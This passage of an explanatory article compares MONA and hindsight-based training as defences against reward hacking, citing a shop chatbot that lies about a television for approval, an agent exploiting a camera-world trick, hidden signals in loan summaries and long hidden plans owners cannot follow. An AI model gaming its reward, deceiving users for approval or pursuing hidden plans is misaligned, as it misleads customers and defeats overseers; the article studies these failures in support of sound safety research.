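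A short-sighted system depends entirely on its judges to look ahead. If a judge doesn't notice that the belt ends in a drop, the robot gets approval for putting the vase on the belt, and its score doesn't change when the vase breaks two steps later.

MONA would not have stopped the shop's chatbot from lying either. A false claim about a television is a single action that wins immediate approval, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent this kind of reward hacking. Training on immediate ratings already resembles MONA, since the system aims only for approval of its current response and leaves the forecasting to the raters. The shopping experiment is therefore also evidence of how badly short-sighted training can go when judges are easily misled.

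Judges could take more care than a customer rating a chat. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from a research project or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But people betting on the final score might notice the hidden signals in a loan summary and predict a high score without anybody pointing out that the score is unfair.

Human judgement is also expensive, so developers would probably train a model to imitate it. Heath tried this in the camera world. Two simple models estimated how likely each action was to belong to the intended behaviour or to the trick, and the difference between the estimates became the agent's reward. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

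An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this result may only reflect weak training. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. Longer training might make the agent more useful or bring the trick back.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Neither method needs a simulator if developers can ask people later. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer twice. If somebody asks for travel advice, the extension requests one rating after the conversation and another when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation.

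In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 conversations and rated 71 of them a second time. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked it against other sources. The sample is tiny, and the change in trust is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The ratings were used only for research, not to train a chatbot.

Other work would train systems on information that arrives after they respond. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message. If a user asked for a yes or no and then has to repeat the request, the first answer was probably wrong. This method catches problems that appear within a conversation, but not those that take a month to emerge. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes rewarding systems according to slower changes in their users, such as losing skills by relying on AI.

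Training on outcomes also helps agents complete long tasks, which gives developers another reason to do it. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) presents a method that makes such training more stable and efficient by using hindsight about an agent's attempts. As these methods improve, developers will find MONA's loss of performance harder to accept.

### Evidence that could decide between them

The two methods have mostly succeeded on tests that suit them. A fairer experiment would train three copies of the same model, one on immediate ratings, one on simulated outcomes and one with MONA, using tasks that make it possible both to lie easily and to carry out long hidden plans. The researchers would give the judges and the simulator known weaknesses, then wait to see the real results, including changes that nobody had requested.

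If the model trained on simulated outcomes learned more hidden plans as the tasks grew longer, that would favour MONA. If careful judges with plenty of time still approved actions that turned out badly, and the simulator identified most of those actions, that would favour hindsight. Hindsight may suit shopping advice, where outcomes are easy to define but hard for a customer to foresee, while MONA may suit an agent that manages a company's computers, which has many more opportunities for plans that its owners can't follow.

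Developers can also combine the methods. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA in which the agent trains on real rewards for a fixed number of steps and on the judge's approval for everything after that. If the reward function covered the vase, a window of a few steps would be enough for the robot to learn from the breakage, even if the judge had overlooked the belt. In the camera world, a longer window made up for a less accurate judge, but it also made the trick more likely. The window could be longer when the trick took more steps. In practice nobody knows how many steps a harmful plan would take, so the window would have to be short.

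Another option is to use hindsight to train the judges instead of the system. A judge who had watched other vases fall off conveyor belts would mark the robot down as soon as it reached for the belt, and the robot's score would not depend on the result of that particular action. But judges who learned only to approve whatever had scored well before would also approve successful tricks, so they would need to understand why the earlier actions had turned out well.
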